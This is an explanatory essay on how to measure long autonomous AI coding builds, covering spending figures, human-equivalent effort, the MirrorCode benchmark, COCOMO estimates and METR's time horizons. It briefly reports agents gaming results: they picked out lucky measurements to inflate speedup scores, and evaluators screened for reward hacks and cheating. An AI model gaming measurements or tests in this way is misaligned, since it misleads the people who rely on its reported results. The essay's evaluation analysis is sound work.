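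Even real payments by a satisfied customer wouldn't measure how much human work the agents had done. If spending measured work, at $150 an hour the $44.38 compiler by Huang and colleagues would represent about 18 minutes of skilled labor, and Carlini's 133 hours. No programmer writes a C compiler in 18 minutes, and the figure is that low only because DeepSeek's price is low. If DeepSeek had charged ten times as much, the same compiler would have counted as about three hours of work.

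The error can also go in the opposite direction, because agents can spend a lot and achieve nothing. In METR's July study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Their best scores improved as they spent more, but only because the agents had picked out lucky measurements. The final versions were no faster than the starting point when METR measured them again.

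Tunguz, who writes an investor's blog, compares OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays to a factory that pays for a second and a third shift. The comparison is apt because a factory manager couldn't tell from the added shifts alone whether productivity had tripled, and would also need to know how many usable parts the night shifts made.

Rewarding high usage also changes how people behave. IT之家 reports that some companies ranked their heaviest AI users on leaderboards earlier in 2026 to encourage staff to use AI. Some employees responded by "tokenmaxxing", or using as much AI as possible with little regard for the results. By summer, a growing number of companies doubted that the productivity gains justified the expense. In a company with such a leaderboard, token use is no longer even a reliable sign of how much help people need from agents.

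### What input figures are good for

The most obvious use of these measures is budgeting. Going by Carlini's account, a company running a similar team of agents can plan for about $10 a session and $1,400 a day, adjusted for current prices. Growth figures also help. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that rate for the list-price value of researchers' usage. A budget that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so whoever pays for it has to either expect growth to slow or set limits.

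Inputs also allow a fair comparison between systems when everyone does the same task and the same measure of success applies to all. A pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave every participant eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

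METR's July study does this with money, and includes people working without AI in the comparison. The task came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two frequent contributors and inferred from their answers that a person needs about 16 hours to gain each further 1% of speed. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. It then ran agents on the same problem and tracked how much they sped up training per dollar spent.

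METR defines the expenditure horizon as the amount of spending at which agents and people would achieve the same improvement. Agents are the better value only below that amount. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR estimated horizons between zero and $3,000 for the models it tested. At a horizon of $3,000, an agent and people would each achieve a speedup of about 1.2%, and further spending on the agent would buy less improvement than the same money spent on people. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but these were small compared with what people had already put into the problem.

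The human side of this estimate is uncertain because it rests mainly on two interviews and an assumed wage, and METR says the true cost could be much higher or lower. The method is still much stronger than comparing an agent's bill with a salary, because it measures what each dollar achieved. It also includes computing costs that a token bill leaves out. METR's agents had constant access to four servers with powerful AI chips, and experiments on these servers made up roughly 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

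Finally, input figures help readers spot results that depended on unusually high spending. For example, two teams' agents might produce equally good compilers, one on the first try for $20,000 and the other after fifty tries at $20,000 each. If the second team publishes only the cost of its best run, the two results look equal, even though that team spent $1 million. A small company that wanted to repeat Cursor's browser build couldn't tell from Cursor's post whether it would need thousands of dollars or millions.

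## Human-equivalent effort as the measure, and how it is estimated

The time a person would need to write a program doesn't change when a provider raises its prices or speeds up its model. The cost of using a model can rise or fall from one version to the next. On MirrorCode's programs, GPT-5.5 costs three times as much as the older GPT-5, while Claude Opus 4.7 costs a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

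People who have never run an agent can also understand human-equivalent effort. A manager who hears that a build took 4 billion tokens probably has nothing to compare it with. If the same build would have taken one engineer three months, the manager can compare that with a hiring plan, a deadline or a contractor's quote. The unit works equally well for a compiler, a game or an accounting system.

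Human-equivalent effort is hard to estimate because it describes work nobody did. Someone has to estimate how long a project would take without AI, and the answer depends heavily on who they imagine doing it. Suppose the job is a parser, a program that reads structured text. An engineer who has already written two parsers might finish in a week. An equally good engineer who is new to parsing might need five weeks, two of them spent reading. If the customer only needs the parser to handle common inputs, each might need half as long. Honest estimates for the same parser could therefore range from half a week to five weeks.

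### Four ways to estimate a whole program

The quickest way to estimate human effort is to ask an expert. An engineer looks at the program and estimates how long it would take to write, preferably by splitting it into parts and adding up the time for each. Experts can allow for things that a formula would miss, such as a long file that is easy to write or a short one that took someone a month to get right. But they usually picture themselves or a colleague doing the work, and they can forget to include debugging. Asking several engineers separately at least shows how much their estimates differ.

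The original project's history gives an estimate based on real work. Most projects record who made each change to the code and when, but not how many hours they worked. If one scientist wrote a tool over three years, the effort would be about seven person-months at one day a week, or about 29 at four days a week. The history also includes features that the scientist later removed and time spent learning the subject. It can therefore show roughly how much effort the program took the first time, which may be far more than it would take to write again.

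Formulas based on code size need only a line count. They are derived from records of past projects, so they estimate the effort of a typical team on those projects, even when the new project is unlike them.

Language models can also estimate human effort, and can do so for thousands of tasks at little cost. OpenAI's study of Codex use relied on such estimates. *WeirdML time horizons*, an analysis of a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, also uses them, and acknowledges that there is no ground truth to check them against. The only partial check compared them with the author's own estimates for three tasks, and suggested that the models' figures were much too high, especially where a task demanded a high score. Comparisons between tasks would still hold if all the figures were too high by the same factor, but an error that grows with the required score distorts them.

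Estimates of human effort also depend on who does the work and with what tools. The WeirdML estimates are for a median AI researcher working without AI, while METR's human times come from experienced contractors, some of whom could use language models. A task rated at ten hours on one scale may therefore have a different rating on the other.

| Method | Developer's skill | Prior knowledge | Specification | Quality standard |
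| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert judgment | Whoever the expert pictures, often a peer | Often more than a newcomer would have | As the expert understands the job | Often unstated |
| Project history | The people who wrote the program | Grew during the project | Changed during the project | Whatever its users accepted |
| Code-size formula | Typical of the teams in the records | Familiar with this kind of software | Mostly settled before design starts | Tested and documented |
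| Language model | Whatever the prompt specifies | Whatever the prompt specifies | The text given to the model | Often unstated |

An estimate with all four columns filled in is more useful than a number of months alone, because a reader who disagrees with an assumption can adjust for it.

### How MirrorCode works

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, defines two of these columns unusually well because each task has an exact specification and standard of success. The estimator therefore mostly has to decide who the developer is and what that person already knows.

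The benchmark consists of 25 existing command-line programs, including small Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, programming language interpreters, and software for cryptography and compression. The agent gets a program's documentation, some example tests and a working copy of the program. It can run the copy on any input and see the output, but it can't see the source code. Epoch AI points out that the agent therefore has to devise a structure for the whole program and can't translate the original piece by piece.

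Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and the agent solves the task only if its version prints exactly the same text as the original on every test. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent. If the agent could see them all, it could write a table of the right answers instead of building the program.

Epoch AI also blocked other ways of cheating. Agents have no internet access, so they can't look up the source code or download someone else's library. Scoring takes place on a separate system that doesn't contain the original program, so agents gain nothing by secretly passing their inputs to it. As a further check, the team told agents to cheat if they could, and none succeeded.

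The budgets are much larger than usual. Many coding benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. For the original paper, Epoch AI and METR allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt, with more for the largest programs, and set no time limit. Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days.

### What the models have rebuilt

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 32%. All three are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI estimated that the leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could complete only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

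The leaderboard has since switched to a harder set of tasks, so its scores aren't comparable with those from June. It drops the ten smallest programs and keeps the other 15. Models must rebuild each one in two languages, usually Go, which is widely used, and Ada, which is much rarer. With three attempts per task, each model gets 90 runs.

The 56% is an average for one model. Taken together, the models perfectly rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs (68%) at least once, according to the paper as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*. Another four programs had a run that passed more than 99% of the tests. The agents struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code, and also did badly on a mathematics package and a library for verifying email senders.

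Gotree is one of the four near misses. The original has about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands for working with evolutionary trees. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an edge case in a rarely used command for handling dates. Under MirrorCode's rule that is a failure, but Epoch AI treats gotree as essentially rebuilt. That seems right, since hardly any customer would reject the program over that command. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both reached this score in several programming languages, at costs of $100 to $400. In the run that Epoch AI highlights, Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251.

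The human estimate may overstate what the models achieved, because all the programs are open source and the models have probably seen the original code in training. A model that remembered half of gotree would have done less work than an engineer who had never seen it. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorization. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on others that did, so memorization can't account for most of the results, though Epoch AI doesn't rule out that it helped.

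### Where 2–17 weeks comes from

Epoch AI's estimate for gotree begins with "We believe" and comes with no derivation. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Tom Adamczewski, MirrorCode's first listed author, called the benchmark's human times guesses and said, "We don't have data on this." He was discussing a different program, which converts the text format Markdown into web pages. The original program has about 16,000 lines of C. He guessed that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks to rebuild it, and called that guess extremely speculative.

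He recorded the podcast before the benchmark's release, so the range for gotree may have had more thought behind it. The range is still expert judgment, and its top is 8.5 times its bottom, which suggests how little anyone knows.

At the low end, two weeks or ten working days, the engineer would have to finish four of gotree's commands every day and match the original's output exactly. That would require an engineer who knows evolutionary trees well and finds that most of the commands share the same underlying code. At the high end, 17 weeks or 85 working days, each command could take about two days, which looks more comfortable for a good engineer who is new to the subject.

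The human estimate depends heavily on how separable the commands are. A reader who commented on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that MirrorCode's programs are mostly collections of standard functions with little overall architecture, so agents can complete them in small pieces. The objection is somewhat convincing for a toolkit like gotree, but if it is right, the job is also easier for people, and the human estimate should move toward two weeks. It is less convincing for the interpreters, where a change to one part of a language can affect many others.

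The speedup implied by this range depends on how the engineer's time is counted. At 40 hours a week, 2 to 17 weeks is 80 to 680 working hours, or roughly 6 to 49 times the agent's 14 hours. If nights and weekends are included, since the agent works through them, the same range is 336 to 2,856 hours, or 24 to 204 times the agent's time. The calendar figure matters to someone waiting for the program, while the working hours matter more to whoever pays the engineer.

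The range is precise enough to compare the model's cost with an engineer's. At $150 an hour, the rate METR used in its study of spending, an engineer would cost between $12,000 and $102,000, while the model cost $251. Even if the two-week estimate were four times too long, the engineer would still cost about twelve times as much. Whether gotree represents two weeks or four months of human work matters much more for tracking how quickly AI is improving, because moving from two-week programs to four-month programs would be a great deal of progress.

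### The 19-day run

Epoch AI also describes a run on one of MirrorCode's largest programs in which an agent worked for 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. The run was about 33 times as long as the gotree run and ten times as expensive. Epoch AI thinks the hardest programs in the benchmark would take an unassisted engineer months, but the length of the run alone does not show that the agent completed a project of that size.

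The 19-day run probably didn't succeed. Epoch AI's benchmark page and newsletter give its length and cost but not its score. According to The Decoder, no model fully solved any program in the benchmark's Large group, and the run's program, described as "one of the largest", is most likely in that group. But Clark quotes the paper as reporting that models had rebuilt large programs, including Apple's configuration language pkl. Both accounts can be true if pkl, at 61,000 lines, is in the Medium group. If it isn't, The Decoder's account is wrong and the 19-day run could have succeeded.

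A failed run may still leave a lot of working software. Models that don't solve a MirrorCode task typically pass at least 90% of its tests. One could give such a run partial credit in proportion to the tests it passes, so that a ten-person-month program that passes 95% of its tests would count as 9.5 person-months.

The share of tests passed can be a very misleading measure of how much of the human effort a build represents. A program that fails 100 of 2,000 tests scores 95%, whatever the cause of the failures. If all 100 concern one command that the agent never got to, an engineer might add it in a few days. If they fail because the agent chose a poor way to store numbers at the start, the engineer might have to rewrite half the program. Crediting an unfinished build with human effort therefore requires estimating how long a person would take to finish it and subtracting that from the estimate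 for the whole.

Under the leaderboard's current rules, the 19-day run would have ended after seven days.

### What a code-size formula gives

The best-known formula for estimating effort from code size is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the American software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. Boehm fitted it to the records of 63 projects. The basic version has a setting called organic mode for fairly small teams writing a familiar kind of software without tight constraints:

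person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

Because the exponent is slightly above 1, a program twice as long takes a little more than twice the effort (2^1.05 ≈ 2.07). Larger projects need more coordination. For gotree's 16,000 lines, the calculation is:

16^1.05 ≈ 18.4

2.4 × 18.4 ≈ 44 person-months

The COCOMO estimate is 11 times the top of Epoch AI's range (17 weeks, or about 3.9 months) and nearly 100 times the bottom. A headline based on it would say that the agent did almost four developer-years of work in 14 hours.

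Converting the estimates into lines of finished code per working day makes the disagreement easier to judge. A person-month in COCOMO is 152 hours, or 19 eight-hour days.

| Estimate for 16,000 lines | Working days | Lines per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, 2 weeks | 10 | 1,600 |
| Epoch AI, 17 weeks | 85 | 188 |
| COCOMO, 44 person-months | 838 | 19 |

Few people could write 1,600 lines of correct code a day for two weeks, so the low end makes sense only if the engineer's version is much shorter than the original. COCOMO's figure of 19 lines a day is so low because typing is a small part of the work it covers.

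Most of the gap comes from the difference between creating a program and rebuilding one. The people who first wrote a tool like gotree had to decide which commands it should have, what each should print, and what should happen when a file is damaged or a date is missing. They would have tried some choices and then changed their minds. Somebody rebuilding the tool can run a command in the original and see what it does. They also have ready-made tests that show at once whether a change has broken something.

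Boehm's formula starts only after a team has agreed on its requirements, so it leaves out the earliest decisions about what to build. It still includes the smaller decisions that programmers make as they work. A requirements document might ask for "a command to remove branches from a tree" and leave dozens of details for the programmers to settle. In MirrorCode, every detail that the tests check is already settled, down to the last character of output.

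COCOMO also covers work that a MirrorCode solution doesn't need, such as project management and manuals. Boehm's schedule formula, 2.5 × (person-months)^0.38, gives about 10.5 months for a 44-person-month project, which implies an average team of about four. Four people have to divide the work and explain their code to one another. Epoch AI's estimate is for one engineer, and nobody checks whether the code is readable. Tools have also improved since 1981. Go comes with code for sorting, reading files and handling text, much of which Boehm's teams would have had to write.

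Several differences combined could account for the factor of 11. Suppose, for illustration, that modern tools halve the work, a complete specification halves it again, and working alone with no manuals to write halves it a third time. Then 44 person-months become 5.5, or about 24 weeks, which is not far above Epoch AI's 17 weeks.

COCOMO was never very precise. Boehm found that the basic version came within a factor of two of the true effort on only about 60% of the projects he had fitted it to. The estimate also depends on the choice of mode. The mode for tightly constrained projects, 3.6 × (thousands of lines)^1.20, gives about 100 person-months for gotree. The formula is still a reasonable rough check for a new product whose behavior nobody has decided yet, but it is a poor guide to a rebuild. Many of the best-known autonomous builds have been at least partly rebuilds. Carlini's agents,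 for example, could test their compiler against GCC.

### Padded code and uncertain line counts

For 100,000 lines, the organic formula gives:

2.4 × 100^1.05 ≈ 302 person-months

That is about 25 developer-years. The formula gives about the same figure for Carlini's compiler, which has a similar number of lines. For the million lines of Cursor's browser, it gives nearly 3,400 person-months, or more than 280 developer-years, although the browser only partly worked.

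The formula counts padding the same as useful code. If merging duplicate functions cut Carlini's compiler from 100,000 lines to 80,000, COCOMO's estimate would fall from 302 to 239 person-months, a drop of more than five developer-years. Padding the original program to 200,000 lines would raise the estimate by 323 person-months.

Boehm's records came from projects in which people wrote the code. People get tired of writing the same function again, which kept line counts loosely tied to effort. Line counts are a much weaker guide to effort for agents' code, because agents can produce an extra 10,000 lines for a few dollars. An estimator who has to use a formula should apply it to the original program's line count, if there is one, and not to that of the agents' version. This also keeps the agents' choice of language from changing the estimate. If gotree needed 24,000 lines in a wordier language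 than Go, the estimate would rise from 44 to about 68 person-months for the same 40 or so commands.

Even the original's line count can be uncertain. Clark lists pkl at 61,000 lines, while Adamczewski put it at about 100,000. COCOMO converts those counts to about 180 and 302 person-months. MirrorCode also includes qsv_select, which selects and reorders the columns of a table. Clark gives its size as 87,000 lines, for which the formula yields 261 person-months, or nearly 22 years of one person's work. That is implausibly long for such a simple program, so the count presumably covers the whole of qsv, the toolkit from which Epoch AI took this one command.

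### What people would have done otherwise

Even a perfect estimate of the time needed to rebuild a program wouldn't show how much human work an agent had saved, because people might never have spent that time. Gotree, for example, is free, and a biologist who needs it can download it in a minute. MirrorCode's rules also forbid the shortcuts a sensible engineer would take, such as looking at the source code or using somebody else's library. The rules make sense for a test of ability, but they mean that the estimate of 2–17 weeks is for a task that almost no employer would ask for.

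A laboratory that wants to trim and relabel a few thousand evolutionary trees could pay an engineer to write a toolkit from scratch, which might take two months. More likely, someone would spend two days writing a short script around gotree, an existing toolkit, or ask a colleague at another laboratory who already has such a script. If an agent builds a new toolkit overnight, the human-equivalent effort is two months by the usual definition, but the agent has saved the laboratory two days at most.

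In other cases, people would have built nothing without an agent. Suppose a custom program is worth $1,000 to a small company, but an engineer would charge $12,000 to write it, so the company does without. If an agent then builds it for $250, the company is $750 better off. It hasn't saved $12,000, and no engineer has lost any work. As agents get cheaper, more of what they build will probably be programs that people request only because the price is low. Adding up the human-equivalent effort of these programs would give an enormous number of developer-years that nobody would have paid for.

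The estimate is closest to the labor saved when a company has to get a job done and can't buy the result. Stripe's change to its 50-million-line codebase fits this better than gotree does, since no one sells a finished version of Stripe's own code. But the agent saved a team two months of work only if Stripe would otherwise have assigned a team to do it.

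## What METR's time horizon measures and what a long build says about it

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human work, that an AI system should complete half the time. It is based on human times for a whole suite of tasks, whereas an estimate of human effort for gotree describes only that project. Because of how METR calculates the horizon, an agent can finish a project that would take a person two months without having a horizon of two months or more.

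### From timed people to a horizon

METR starts by hiring and timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at UC Berkeley, reanalyze METR's public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task.

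METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the times for the successful ones. One very slow person raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5.

Agents then attempt each task six times, with a limit on tokens and time, and a program scores every run as a success or a failure. METR also looks for reward hacks, runs in which the agent got a passing score without doing what the task required. Several people review the suspicious runs before METR finalizes the scores.

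Finally, METR fits a logistic curve for each agent. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 1 for very short tasks to nearly 0 for very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × log2(h / t)))

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task with human time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance is 50%. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, exp(−β). METR fits h and β to the agent's recorded successes and failures. Many of the tasks belong to families of similar problems, so METR gives less weight to each task in a large family.

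METR's well-known chart plots each model's time horizon against its release date. In the original paper, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their co-authors (2025) estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### Difficulty and running time

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent runs. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. An agent that works four times as fast as a person needs three hours for a task that takes the person 12. Alibaba's 35-hour kernel run therefore doesn't show whether Qwen3.7-Max has a horizon above or below 35 hours. That depends on how long a skilled person would need to make the kernel ten times as fast.

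METR also wants each task to be a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts, so a large total of human time doesn't by itself make a task long. Solving 1,000 one-hour math problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could each take one. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. In a note for METR on the method's limits, one of the original paper's main authors describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labor.

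Some of the most impressive human-effort figures may not pass this test. A change across a large codebase, like the one Fable 5 made at Stripe, can consist of the same edit in thousands of places. If the job would have taken a team two months only because of the number of places, METR would treat it as a short task repeated many times. If each edit broke something else and the team had to work out why, METR would count much of the two months.

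Builds with hundreds of agents raise the same doubt, because a person or an agent has already split the work into pieces. But splitting it may have been hard. In Cursor's browser project, planner agents had to work out the tasks as the code grew. Deciding how the parts of a browser fit together could be a long task in METR's sense, even if writing each part is a short one.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and its β is 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies its odds of success by 0.55. The formula gives these chances:

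| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5 hours | 86% |
| 3 hours | 77% |
| 6 hours | 65% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 35% |
| 48 hours | 23% |
| 96 hours | 14% |
| 170 hours | 9% |

The last row represents about a month of full-time work. The system has a real chance of completing a project that long, which is 14 times its horizon, but it also fails about one in seven tasks that would take a person an hour and a half.

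METR publishes 80% horizons too. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the calculation for this system is:

log2(h / t) = ln(4) / 0.6 ≈ 2.31

t = 12 / 2^2.31 ≈ 2.4 hours

The METR author writes in the note that some tasks are worth automating only if agents succeed at least 98% of the time, especially where errors are costly and hard to spot. At that success rate, the formula gives this system a horizon of about eight minutes.

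METR cannot check such a figure. In the same note, METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent could score only 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon at zero.

The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a single task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

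### What one published success shows

The invented system has a 9.2% chance of completing a 170-hour project on one attempt. If a company makes ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − 0.092)^10 ≈ 62%

The company would then more likely than not have a month-long project to announce, built by a system with a 12-hour horizon.

The announcement would still be some evidence of a longer horizon. A second invented system with a horizon of 170 hours would complete the project half the time. If each system gets one attempt, the second is about 5.5 times as likely to succeed as the first. If each gets ten attempts and the company publishes any success, the second is almost certain to produce one, but it is only 1.6 times as likely to do so as the first. So a reader needs to know the number of attempts to judge whether the success is fairly strong or very weak evidence.

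Real attempts at the same project aren't independent, as GPT-5's results show. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs on a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. An agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so repeated attempts help less than you would expect from the 62%.

Suppose that out of 100 month-long projects, a system always completes 6, never completes 84, and completes each of the other 10 a third of the time. It succeeds on about 9% of single attempts, like the system in the example. Ten attempts at a randomly chosen project would raise the chance of at least one success to about 16%, a much smaller gain than with independent runs.

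But a company can try ten different projects once each instead of retrying one. If success on one has no bearing on the others, the chance that at least one works goes back to about 62%. The company can also choose a project that suits agents, such as one that already has thorough tests. Builders choose which projects to start and which results to publish, whereas METR counts every valid run on every task in its suite, including failures.

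People may also change the conditions partway through a build. Carlini added the GCC test when his agents got stuck. That was sensible engineering, but it means the finished compiler shows what the agents could do with his help. METR, by contrast, sets up the scaffold on a separate group of tasks before the real test begins.

How long a build would take a person is often uncertain too. The estimate for gotree, for example, is 2 to 17 weeks. The invented system's chance of success on such a project would be 16% if the human time is 2 weeks and 3% if it is 17 weeks.

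To estimate a system's horizon from long builds, a company would have to choose many projects in advance and report every result. If a system completed five of ten month-long projects, the usual 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 19% to 81%. With a β of 0.6, its horizon could be from about 31 to 930 hours. METR gets narrower ranges by using many more tasks, most of them much shorter.

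A single success shows that the system can do the job at least sometimes. That matters when assessing whether a system could carry out a dangerous project, because an attacker may be able to keep trying after many failures. A customer paying for one working program needs to know the success rate.

### Too few long tasks

In January 2026 METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from about 170 tasks to 228. METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models on the larger suite, and the new figures mostly fell within the earlier error ranges.

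The suite still had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just 5 of them, and the other 26 relied on estimates. Nguyen and Fithian found that experts supplied 29% of the human times across the whole suite because METR had no valid measurements for those tasks.

The shortage became a problem as models improved, because METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it, and a model that succeeds on most of the longest tasks leaves few failures to fit the curve to. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The longest tasks available took people up to about 30 hours, less than half the top of that interval. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally.

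The results also became more sensitive to how METR analyzed them. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following random noise too closely. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones, according to METR (2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

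A horizon from this period can't be used to check a claim about a month-long build. At 170 hours, the formula extrapolates to more than five times the length of the longest tasks, and the human times for most of the long tasks that shape that end of the curve are estimates.

### The November 2026 update

METR published a new set of evaluations on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models and focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research. The new suite adds tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

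Newsroom America calls the human times for the longer tasks estimates. Kinniment and colleagues' report has an appendix on "difficulty estimation and baselining", so the full suite probably combines estimated and measured times.

Human baselines are so expensive that some reliance on estimates is hard to avoid. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, four attempts at a 40-hour task cost $24,000, and four attempts at a 170-hour task cost $102,000. If all four people fail, their attempts provide no usable baseline time. Four attempts at each of 30 170-hour tasks would cost about $3 million in wages.

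The best models now have a horizon of about one human work week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for this figure and names GPT-6 Astra among the models that have reached it. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. With the original paper's doubling time of seven months, it would grow 3.3-fold a year.

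Both news articles say the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the 2025 paper gave seven months. A trend line through the Time Horizon 1.1 results gives roughly four.

The new horizon roughly agrees with the earlier measurements. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at a little under five hours in December 2025. Growth from 5 hours to 40 in a year is three doublings, or one every four months. The new result is high compared with Cotra's January 2026 forecast. Cotra expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours and gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. The suite has changed since then, so this isn't a strict test of the forecast.

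A month-long build would be much less surprising from a system with a 40-hour horizon. If β were still 0.6, it would have a 22% chance of completing a 170-hour project on one attempt, compared with 9% for the system in the worked example.

The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

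Newsroom America links this gap to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. The method works well in coding and math, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

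Many of the record builds are closer to the tasks on which models do well. Tests can check whether a C compiler compiles a program correctly, and a script can time a kernel. A 40-hour horizon is more relevant to these projects than to a build in which the agent has to decide what makes a good product.

### A flat stretch in the scale

METR's formula assumes that tasks get harder for AI by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and student ability from the same answers. They estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models, then fitted a curve that could bend to the relationship between difficulty and human time.

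The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model therefore needs only a modest improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes, but a much larger one to raise it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which is also a tenfold increase.

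Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the bend was real by fitting their curves to some families of tasks and predicting the results on the others. They compared these predictions with those of a version of METR's method in which β is the same for every model. Their curves had better average scores on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where some of the revised horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

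Frontier models passed this stretch some time ago, so the finding mainly changes the history of the trend. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential. When they plotted their estimates of each model's ability without converting them into human time, the chart was almost identical to METR's after rescaling. METR's figures may therefore be a good measure of overall ability even where the hours attached to them are wrong.

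The finding matters more for future horizons, because difficulty could also rise unevenly with length among longer tasks. If agents find three-month projects hardly harder than one-week projects, because the longer ones mostly need more of the same kind of code, a small improvement could move the horizon from a week to three months. If projects longer than a month instead depend on decisions that agents make badly, the horizon could stay at a month through several generations of better models. Extending a straight line fitted to shorter tasks would not predict either outcome.

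Human time is a poorer guide to difficulty in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak connection between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and that a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically relevant work. Even where the connection holds, horizons can differ between fields. According to the METR author's note, they are 40 to 100 times lower for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software and research tasks. An agent building a game may write the code easily but miss a fault that anyone looking at the screen would notice.

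### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats each task's human time as exact, though that time may be an estimate or come from a few people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. The confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

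The horizons themselves were less stable. If all the human times were off in the same direction by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then really be 17 or 92 hours.

How METR treats failed human attempts also affects the horizons. If someone gives up after ten hours, the task probably takes that person more than ten hours, but METR leaves the attempt out. Including this information raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR omits failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

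METR's figures also depend on how it averages the human times and whom it hires. In the note, the METR author estimates that ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer than geometric means do. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR hired. So would someone who already knew the project, which is why METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor.

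The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times because it depends only on the ratio between horizons. If every human time is twice its true value, horizons of 5 and 10 hours should be 2.5 and 5 hours, which is still one doubling.

An error in METR's human times affects the trend only if it changes with task length. Suppose the times are right for one-hour tasks, but tasks METR lists at 32 hours really take 16. If METR recorded growth from 1 hour to 32, it would count five doublings when there were only four. Over 18 months, it would report a doubling time of 3.6 months instead of the true 4.5.

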